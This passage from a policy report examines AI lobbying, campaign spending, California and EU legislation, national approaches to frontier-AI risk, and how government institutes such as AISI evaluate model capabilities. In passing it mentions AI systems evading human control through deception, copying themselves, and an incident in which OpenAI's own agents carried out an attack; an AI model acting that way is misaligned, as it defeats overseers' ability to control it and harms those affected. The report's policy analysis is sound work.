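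These are outsiders' impressions, because the researchers approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Some of the answers are also out of date. Only four interviewees mentioned donations, but the AI industry's largest campaign fund was only created in August 2025.

Lobbying on AI has grown. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Between July and September, Nvidia declared $2.15 million in lobbying spending, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a quarterly record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD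 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

The declarations show how much companies spent but not what they got for it. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that they also don't show whether a company supported or opposed the bills it lobbied on. Anthropic spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, yet it supported two California safety bills that OpenAI opposed. Personal access may also matter more than the amount spent. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had become close to President Trump, lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

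Companies also control much of the evidence. In November 2026 METR, a research group that tests AI models, published a study that Anthropic had commissioned on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to AI help with coding. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help other companies. That may be a good reason, since publishing such methods might speed up the process that worries people. But the redaction leaves legislators unable to check the estimate, and it came in the month when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

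*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. It used software to extract every source cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the others, while universities, public bodies and civil-society groups cited more research and more law. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators. However, citations are a rough measure of influence. A company's most persuasive evidence may be its own unpublished test results, which it can present in a private meeting.

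A company can also warn that it will leave. On 24 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Companies that cite competition with China are making the same warning on a larger scale, that the whole industry's lead could move abroad. By March 2025, according to Axios (2025), the leading companies had mostly stopped asking for regulation and were talking about growth and beating China. Officials find this argument hard to test because nobody has good figures for how much a given safety rule would slow a company down.

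### Campaign money

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. It raised $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First wants stricter oversight. Its political committee raised $80 million, about half of it from Anthropic. Both sides now have money, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, complained to Infobae that all of it is on the side of no regulation.

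In the end Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, compared with at least 41 of the 48 whom Leading the Future backed. Leading the Future's success rate was much higher, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI. Some winners may not follow the group's line. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

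The networks fought directly over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future.

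This money may work best by deterring legislators, an effect that win rates don't measure. A legislator who watched what happened to Bores might decide not to legislate on AI. On the other hand, the two networks largely stopped spending after the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear angry voters more than AI money.

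The winners Public First supported included Scott Wiener, a California state senator who had written two AI safety bills. Companies fought over both, and only the weaker one became law.

### Two California bills

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

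Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Anthropic did so only after legislators, at its request, narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. OpenAI warned in a letter that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that leaving would not help, because the bill covered any company that did business in California. The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li also opposed the bill.

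Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He began his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise it on what to do. They reported in June 2025 and put most weight on transparency.

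Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of their advice. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), it requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their models from theft. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI lobbied against this bill too, while Anthropic backed it. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, saying that it protected communities while letting the industry thrive.

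| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer submits it to the attorney general | Developer publishes it |
| Off switch | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Liability | The attorney general can sue over harm or an imminent threat | Fines for failing to publish, to report or to follow the company's own plan |
| State oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new board |
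| Companies against | Google, Meta, OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Companies for | Anthropic, Elon Musk (both cautiously) | Anthropic |

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 doesn't explain why he signed SB 53, which also leaves out smaller developers. The clearest difference is how much the bills require of companies. SB 53 requires developers to publish what they do about risk, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to confirm that the measures work. Cost to the industry probably mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggests. But a narrow scope does less harm in a law that only gathers information than in one that seems to guarantee safety, and by 2025 he also had his experts' report to rely on.

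### The fight over general-purpose models in Europe

The EU's AI Act began as a law about uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of general-purpose models. In November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected, and proposed that these developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Two young companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against the duties, arguing that they would hold back Europe's own developers. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022.

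American companies were also lobbying. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues of attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computation threshold for the strictest duties. One interviewee said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry.

Parliament's negotiators refused to give up the duties, and the two sides settled in December. Developers of general-purpose models must provide some documentation, with exceptions for open-source models. Only those whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computation must also test them for serious risks and report incidents. The companies had weakened the rules without removing them. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had this much influence because their governments hoped they would become European rivals to OpenAI, so this was not simply a case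 of dominant companies protecting themselves.

### Who gets to regulate?

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the US federal government to override state AI laws, a power known as pre-emption, and offered a voluntary framework in their place. At the time, 741 AI bills were pending in the states, according to Fortune (2025). In a letter that August to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked him to imagine how hard it would have been to win the Space Race under a tangle of state rules on transistors.

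The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a tax bill. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. He argued that without a federal plan, it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Some Republicans also disliked the ban, and in July 2025 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override them, with support from Leading the Future's non-profit arm, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker*.

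There is a reasonable case for a single national rule, since fifty different laws are expensive to follow and a state as large as California can end up setting policy for everyone. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes that states hold off on certain kinds of AI law for three years in exchange for a federal law requiring frontier developers to disclose how they test for and reduce risks. This is a much better offer than the 2025 ban, which gave the public nothing in return. But states would still be unable to pass those laws for three years, and a great deal can happen in AI within months. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's reworked bill would avoid this problem by overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

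After Congress failed to act, OpenAI began supporting safety laws that the industry can accept, one state at a time, in the hope that Congress will eventually copy them. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls this "reverse federalism". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 1047, often criticises OpenAI but was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed an Illinois bill that requires outside audits.

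### When companies ask for rules

Long before this, on 16 May 2023, Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. Amodei asked for a testing and auditing regime that July. Neither man risked much by asking, because no such bill was close to passing. Time magazine reported that in 2022 OpenAI had privately urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. Wei and colleagues note that companies which support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private.

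OpenAI made more specific requests in August 2026, when it asked California to require companies to monitor new models during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that they might also be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom that new firms often cannot absorb the compliance costs that large firms can.

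OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, security and incident reporting, and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. The rules would apply only to the few laboratories that build the most capable systems. He also endorsed four California bills, including SB 813, which would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. Anthropic also backed SB 813. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills, and said the recent jump in capabilities had led it to reconsider. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's endorsement came too late to help them pass.

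Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" three days later. He argued that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and that regulation was the best way to do this because it would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. This went further than his earlier positions. Anthropic had supported transparency laws until June 2026, when it proposed compulsory outside testing and giving the government power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

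Amodei's second "pacing" essay appeared on 30 November, the day of Burnham's statement to MPs, and set out what a law should contain. Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. The law would also set minimum safety standards and possibly require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises the proposals this way, and adds that Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

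Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day waiting period for its own models, with an exemption for safety research. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it had also paused new frontier releases, in addition to delaying its next model by six weeks. Google had released four new models since mid-October. Delaying a model while a competitor releases several is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start training sooner.

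Critics attacked the proposals on different grounds. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* had argued after the first essay that heavy regulation would strangle new companies and benefit Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) addressed a related risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, that competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law.

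Others thought he asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar repeated his call for a ban on superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with much of the plan but doubted that it could be enforced. He argued that a company could satisfy the letter of a reporting rule without revealing much, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given its embedded evaluators all the access it had promised.

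### What does opposition block?

In the cases above, opposition from AI companies mostly blocked or weakened binding duties. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in the same message in which he wrote that California must act before a catastrophe. European governments accepted that general-purpose models carried risks but argued for codes of conduct. SB 53 left out the audits and specialist board that a government would need for evaluation, since these could have shown whether a company's safety measures worked.

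Company opposition might still block recognition less visibly, by keeping certain dangers out of the discussion. Wei and colleagues heard more about this than about any other kind of influence. It could help explain why state AI committees wrote so little about loss of control, though a committee that set out to attract business might have ignored the subject without company influence. The evidence for and against this explanation is weak, because when nobody raises a danger, there is no vetoed bill to examine.

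Even the evidence on binding rules doesn't prove that the companies caused the result. OpenAI opposed both California bills and lost on the second. A federal bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump has said he wants no binding AI regulation. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Companies can therefore stop a federal law much more easily than they can get one passed.

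More detailed disclosure would help to show whether lobbying changes how legislators see the risk or only the rules they write. American lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed but not the clauses it wanted to change. If the reports included those clauses, researchers could compare each request with the final text, and compare what legislators said about the danger before and after meeting lobbyists. If legislators' statements stayed the same while the clauses disappeared, then the lobbying had affected the rules but not the recognition of the risk.

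### What does support show?

The value of a company's support as evidence depends on what the company knows and what it stands to gain. People usually suspect that large companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. In 2009, the largest American cigarette maker backed federal regulation, and its competitors complained that the law would protect its lead. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried instead that companies would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to limit competition. One thought this motive unlikely because AI developers had not yet found a way to make money, which is hardly true now. Another gave a reason that has held up better, which is that regulatory barriers matter little when a training run costs a billion dollars.

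A plan designed to protect Anthropic would probably look different from Amodei's. The rules that Anthropic proposed in June would exempt almost every start-up, because they would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. A waiting period would hurt the leading company most. Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. An established company trying to benefit from regulation would be expected to want the opposite on both points. There is still some basis for suspecting self-interest, since the rules could cover a well-funded newcomer that gave its models away, and established companies would know the regulators first. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds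 that AI companies would not be the only ones trying to capture a central regulator, since teachers, lawyers and doctors whose work AI threatens would also have reasons to influence it.

OpenAI's change of position is harder to interpret. The Hugging Face intrusion gave it new evidence of danger, but also made regulation more likely and damaged the company's reputation. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. OpenAI had just added expensive monitoring of its own when it asked California to require monitoring, so this explanation fits the facts as well as a sincere change of mind does.

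Over the next few years, it could become easier to distinguish companies that believe their own warnings from those acting out of commercial interest. A company that believes its warnings should keep supporting a bill when amendments burden it more than its rivals, and should tell legislators the same things in private as it says in public. It should also be willing to show officials evidence it withholds from competitors, such as the material that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

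Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether AI companies believe their own public warnings. Court cases eventually forced the tobacco companies to release papers showing they had known about the dangers they denied. The Federal Trade Commission has already sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for information about safety incidents, according to Infobae, and Democrats in the new Congress are promising subpoenas. If researchers at these companies have been giving their managers the same warnings that the chief executives give in public, the warnings are sincere, though officials would still need to find out whether the researchers are right.

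## Why do governments with the same evidence reach different views?

The United States, China, the European Union, Britain, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023. Three years later, the EU has a binding law on frontier models. Britain has a testing institute but no such law. China controls what chatbots may say, and the US federal government relies mostly on voluntary promises.

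These governments have not had quite the same evidence. Anyone can read the *International AI Safety Report*, but AISI has also tested models before their release, while most African governments depend on what others publish. But access cannot explain the largest change of position, that of the United States, which had its own testing centre both before and after the change.

### The United States

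President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It covered discrimination, privacy and jobs, and described three dangers from the most capable models: they could evade human control through deception, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights, and what their red-teaming had found. But the order did not require a model to pass any test.

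President Donald Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he made it American policy to maintain "global AI dominance". New evidence is unlikely to explain the change, because the first full edition of the international review, published that month, described much the same dangers as the order.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, while China and about 60 other countries signed it. Britain's complaint, almost the opposite of Vance's, was that the text dealt too lightly with national security.

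The Trump administration still recognised some AI risks. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that frontier models might help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and told the government to test for this. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems, but it recommended removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk.

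In 2026 the Trump administration went further than Biden had. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July it had spent two months restricting frontier models and selectively releasing them, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Yet when the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace in September, Trump said the United States would not slow down, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord.

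On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its purpose is to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. The other members named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Its report is due within 120 days, or by early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The report should show whether the administration treats loss of control as a risk in its own right or only as an obstacle to American leadership.

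By then Clayton will face a different Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but still expect the states to move faster. Democrats also gained six governorships, giving them 30. Some state legislators had already broken with Washington. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all".

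### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts uses of AI into categories with different rules. It bans some uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It classes others as high-risk, including software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Lighter duties apply to chatbots, which must tell people they are talking to a machine. Most other uses carry no new duties.

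A frontier model doesn't fit these categories because it has no single use, so legislators created a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can change the figure or add models below it to the category. The preamble mentions weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and problems of human control. In July 2025 a voluntary code of practice listed four risks in particular for developers to assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Act's duties for these models became binding that August, and the Commission's AI Office could enforce them a year later.

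Putting the categories in law protects them from a change of leader. Trump could end Biden's reporting duties by signing an order, but the Commission needs the European Parliament and the member states to amend the Act. But a law can also set a deadline that nobody is ready to meet. Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards setting out how companies could comply were late.

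An amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The National Law Review reported that it postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. European companies had been asking for relief, so the late standards were not the only reason for the delay. But the Omnibus left the main duties for frontier models in force, so it is weak evidence that Europe had become less worried about those models.

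### China

China began with the effects of AI on public opinion. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a technical document of February 2024, at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to test questions on political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters had to be acceptable. China therefore had a compulsory pass-or-fail test before most other governments did, but the test shows very little about whether a model could help build a weapon or escape control.

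Those dangers appear instead in non-binding guidance. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version, published a year later, gave more attention to loss of control and to weapons. Newer binding rules, such as those on humanlike AI services that took effect in July 2026, have again covered how chatbots interact with the public.

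American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 20 September 2026, senior officials from both countries promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump met Xi that week, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

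Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but only if the government using it knows what happened. In July, even OpenAI was slow to recognise an attack by its own agents.

### African governments

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied how African governments present AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, dated 2023 to 2026, and read the strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. They coded each strategy for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and how specific it was about institutions. They sorted the speeches by whether the speaker mainly promoted development, mainly stressed governance or balanced the two.

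All thirteen national strategies scored high on development. Attention to safety varied much more, with two countries (Nigeria and Morocco) rated high, four medium-high, one medium and six low. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risk. But most of the safety discussion concerned disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little about "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power, the weakening of human oversight and advanced systems that pursue goals of their own.

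Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." A strategy may reflect the views of the specialists who drafted it more than those of the ministers who approved it, so a researcher who read only the strategy or only the speeches could misjudge the government.

The scores are rough, because Iluobe and Selvan assigned them by reading the documents and do not report checking whether other readers would give the same scores. They left out some documents because of language, and the countries they studied are among the most active in Africa, where most states have no AI strategy. They also warn that governments often promise more in their strategies than they can deliver.

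One possible reason for the pattern is that governments that still have to provide electricity and clinics have more urgent priorities than safety. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only part of the explanation, because disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm in Africa. They add that bias and privacy have identifiable victims and fit existing kinds of regulation, while structural risks do not. Reports by US state AI committees support this second explanation, since they show a similar pattern in a rich country.

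| Government | Dangers from advanced AI in its official documents | What binds frontier developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | 2023: weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control; 2025: mainly weapons and cyberattacks | No general safety law; export controls have affected some models |
| European Union | 2024–25: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
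| China | 2024–25: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Assessment and registration of public services, mainly for content |
| African states studied | 2023–26: mostly disinformation, bias, privacy and jobs | No specific duties in the strategies studied |
| Britain | 2023–26: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | No specific law |

### The "Call for Control"

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement by political leaders. Støre had explained his concern a few days earlier in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He argued that governments would step in if the heads of three arms companies said they were losing control of their products.

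*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The number of countries had reached 21 by the day after the launch, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch.

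The leaders ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to agree common standards, share reports of serious incidents and help all regions access expertise. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

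The statement does not commit its signatories to anything enforceable. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency, sets no thresholds and leaves open who would make the testing mandatory. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wanted Europe and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports. His objection applies most strongly to the EU, which already had a binding law on the subject. Kenya has no frontier developers to regulate, so a statement like this was one of the few ways its government could have a say.

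Seven weeks later, France produced its own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September statement and promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Ten AI companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, but only six countries did: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed. The companies promised ways to shut their models down, and evaluations are to cover loss of control as well as misuse. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement.

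Britain took part in the Paris meeting and preferred to work through its own institute and the G20. Three days later it agreed to cooperate with Norway on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its absence from the September list is therefore weak evidence of how seriously it took the danger, especially since Burnham made his promise to the United Nations the next day.

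### Which explanation fits best?

American politicians most readily cite rivalry with China as their reason for refusing to slow down. That rivalry may also explain why the two leading AI powers stayed out of both calls, since each would be accepting limits that the other had not. But Biden also treated China as a rival, and restricted its access to advanced chips a year before he signed his order. China still makes companies register their chatbots despite the same rivalry.

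Trump's policy on chips is also hard to reconcile with a strategy of beating China above all else. By May 2026, his administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, although none had been shipped. Members of both parties now want to restrict those sales. Rivalry with China makes it harder to agree to a slowdown, but politicians who share a concern about that rivalry can draw different conclusions from it.

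Some of the resistance to binding rules comes from governments' economic interest in domestic AI companies. France and Germany tried to weaken the EU's duties for general-purpose models in 2023, when each had a promising young developer to protect. In 2026 France backed voluntary commitments that its own developer would sign. But California, which has more leading AI companies than any other state, passed a binding law, SB 53, while the federal government did not. African governments have no frontier developers to protect, yet they wrote less about loss of control than China, which does. Domestic AI companies seem to affect how much a government demands of developers more than which dangers it names.

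The best evidence that party control affects how governments view AI risk comes from the United States. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day he took office, though the AI companies, the rivalry with China and the published science had barely changed since the day before. In Britain, by contrast, a Labour government kept the AI Safety Institute that a Conservative government had founded. Republicans are not united either. Nearly all Republican senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from the 2025 tax bill. And in 2026, with the same party still in power, Trump's administration began restricting models soon after Anthropic announced one with unusual hacking abilities. Party control can explain a sudden reversal, but evidence of a danger to national security still seems to influence the same politicians.

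Legal traditions help explain the form of each government's rules. The AI Act follows the EU's long practice of setting safety requirements for products before they go on sale. China extended its existing system of internet censorship to chatbots. Britain at first left AI to its existing regulators, and American presidents often act by executive order when Congress does not. But legal traditions change slowly, so they cannot explain the American reversal of 2025 or the EU's decision to postpone its own deadlines.

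Having more officials who can read the evidence probably helps a government mainly to describe a risk more precisely. Britain's warnings in November 2026 drew on three years of work by AISI. Iluobe and Selvan report that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and argue that tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions. However, technical staff did not prevent the American reversal, and Støre was responding to public warnings from AI companies rather than to test results from a Norwegian laboratory.

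Kenya and South Africa also suggest that a government need not build expertise first. Iluobe and Selvan had found little about structural risks in either country's documents, but both presidents later signed the September statement, which says that AI must remain under human control. Neither country could have trained many specialists in the few months between. They more likely signed because of the summer's incidents and an invitation from other leaders, and signing required very little of them.

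The new Congress in January 2027 will be a further test of whether party control affects how lawmakers view AI risk. The majority in both houses will be different, while the president, the leading companies and the rivalry with China will be much the same. If committees begin to hold hearings on loss of control over AI and pass bills that their Republican predecessors would not, the change of party will be a likely reason. That explanation will be weaker if another serious incident happens first.

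## How does a government measure what an AI system can do?

Officials find out what a model can do through capability evaluations, which testers usually run with the model's safeguards switched off. AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025, in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### From a worry to a task

An evaluation begins with a harm that someone wants to prevent. A minister might worry that criminals will use AI to break into a government department. Testers can't let a model attack a real department, so they need a task that stands in for the attack. They also have to decide what sort of help worries them, because a model that can advise a skilled criminal may not be able to carry out an attack alone.

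AISI uses two kinds of task to test what models can do alone. The simpler kind is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden text. AISI grades these challenges from beginner to expert. No model could complete an expert one before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

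Each challenge tests a particular skill, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps. The attack starts with an intruder already inside the network and ends when the intruder controls all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Software can score both kinds of task by checking whether the model has reached the flag or step, so testers can repeat the tasks easily and people have little reason to dispute the score.

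### Getting the best out of the model

Testers next need the model itself, and they depend on its developer for a version without safeguards. They also need to know which version they have, since developers keep improving a model while others are testing it. In spring 2026 people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, traced part of the disagreement to differences between two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, and the later one was much stronger.

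Testers then try to bring out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. Much of this depends on how long they let the model work, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) compare testing a model on a small token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, and in the main experiment the budgets were ten to a thousand times larger than usual. When the record of a model's work grew too long, the model summarised the earlier parts and carried on. It could also submit up to 999 answers to the same problem.

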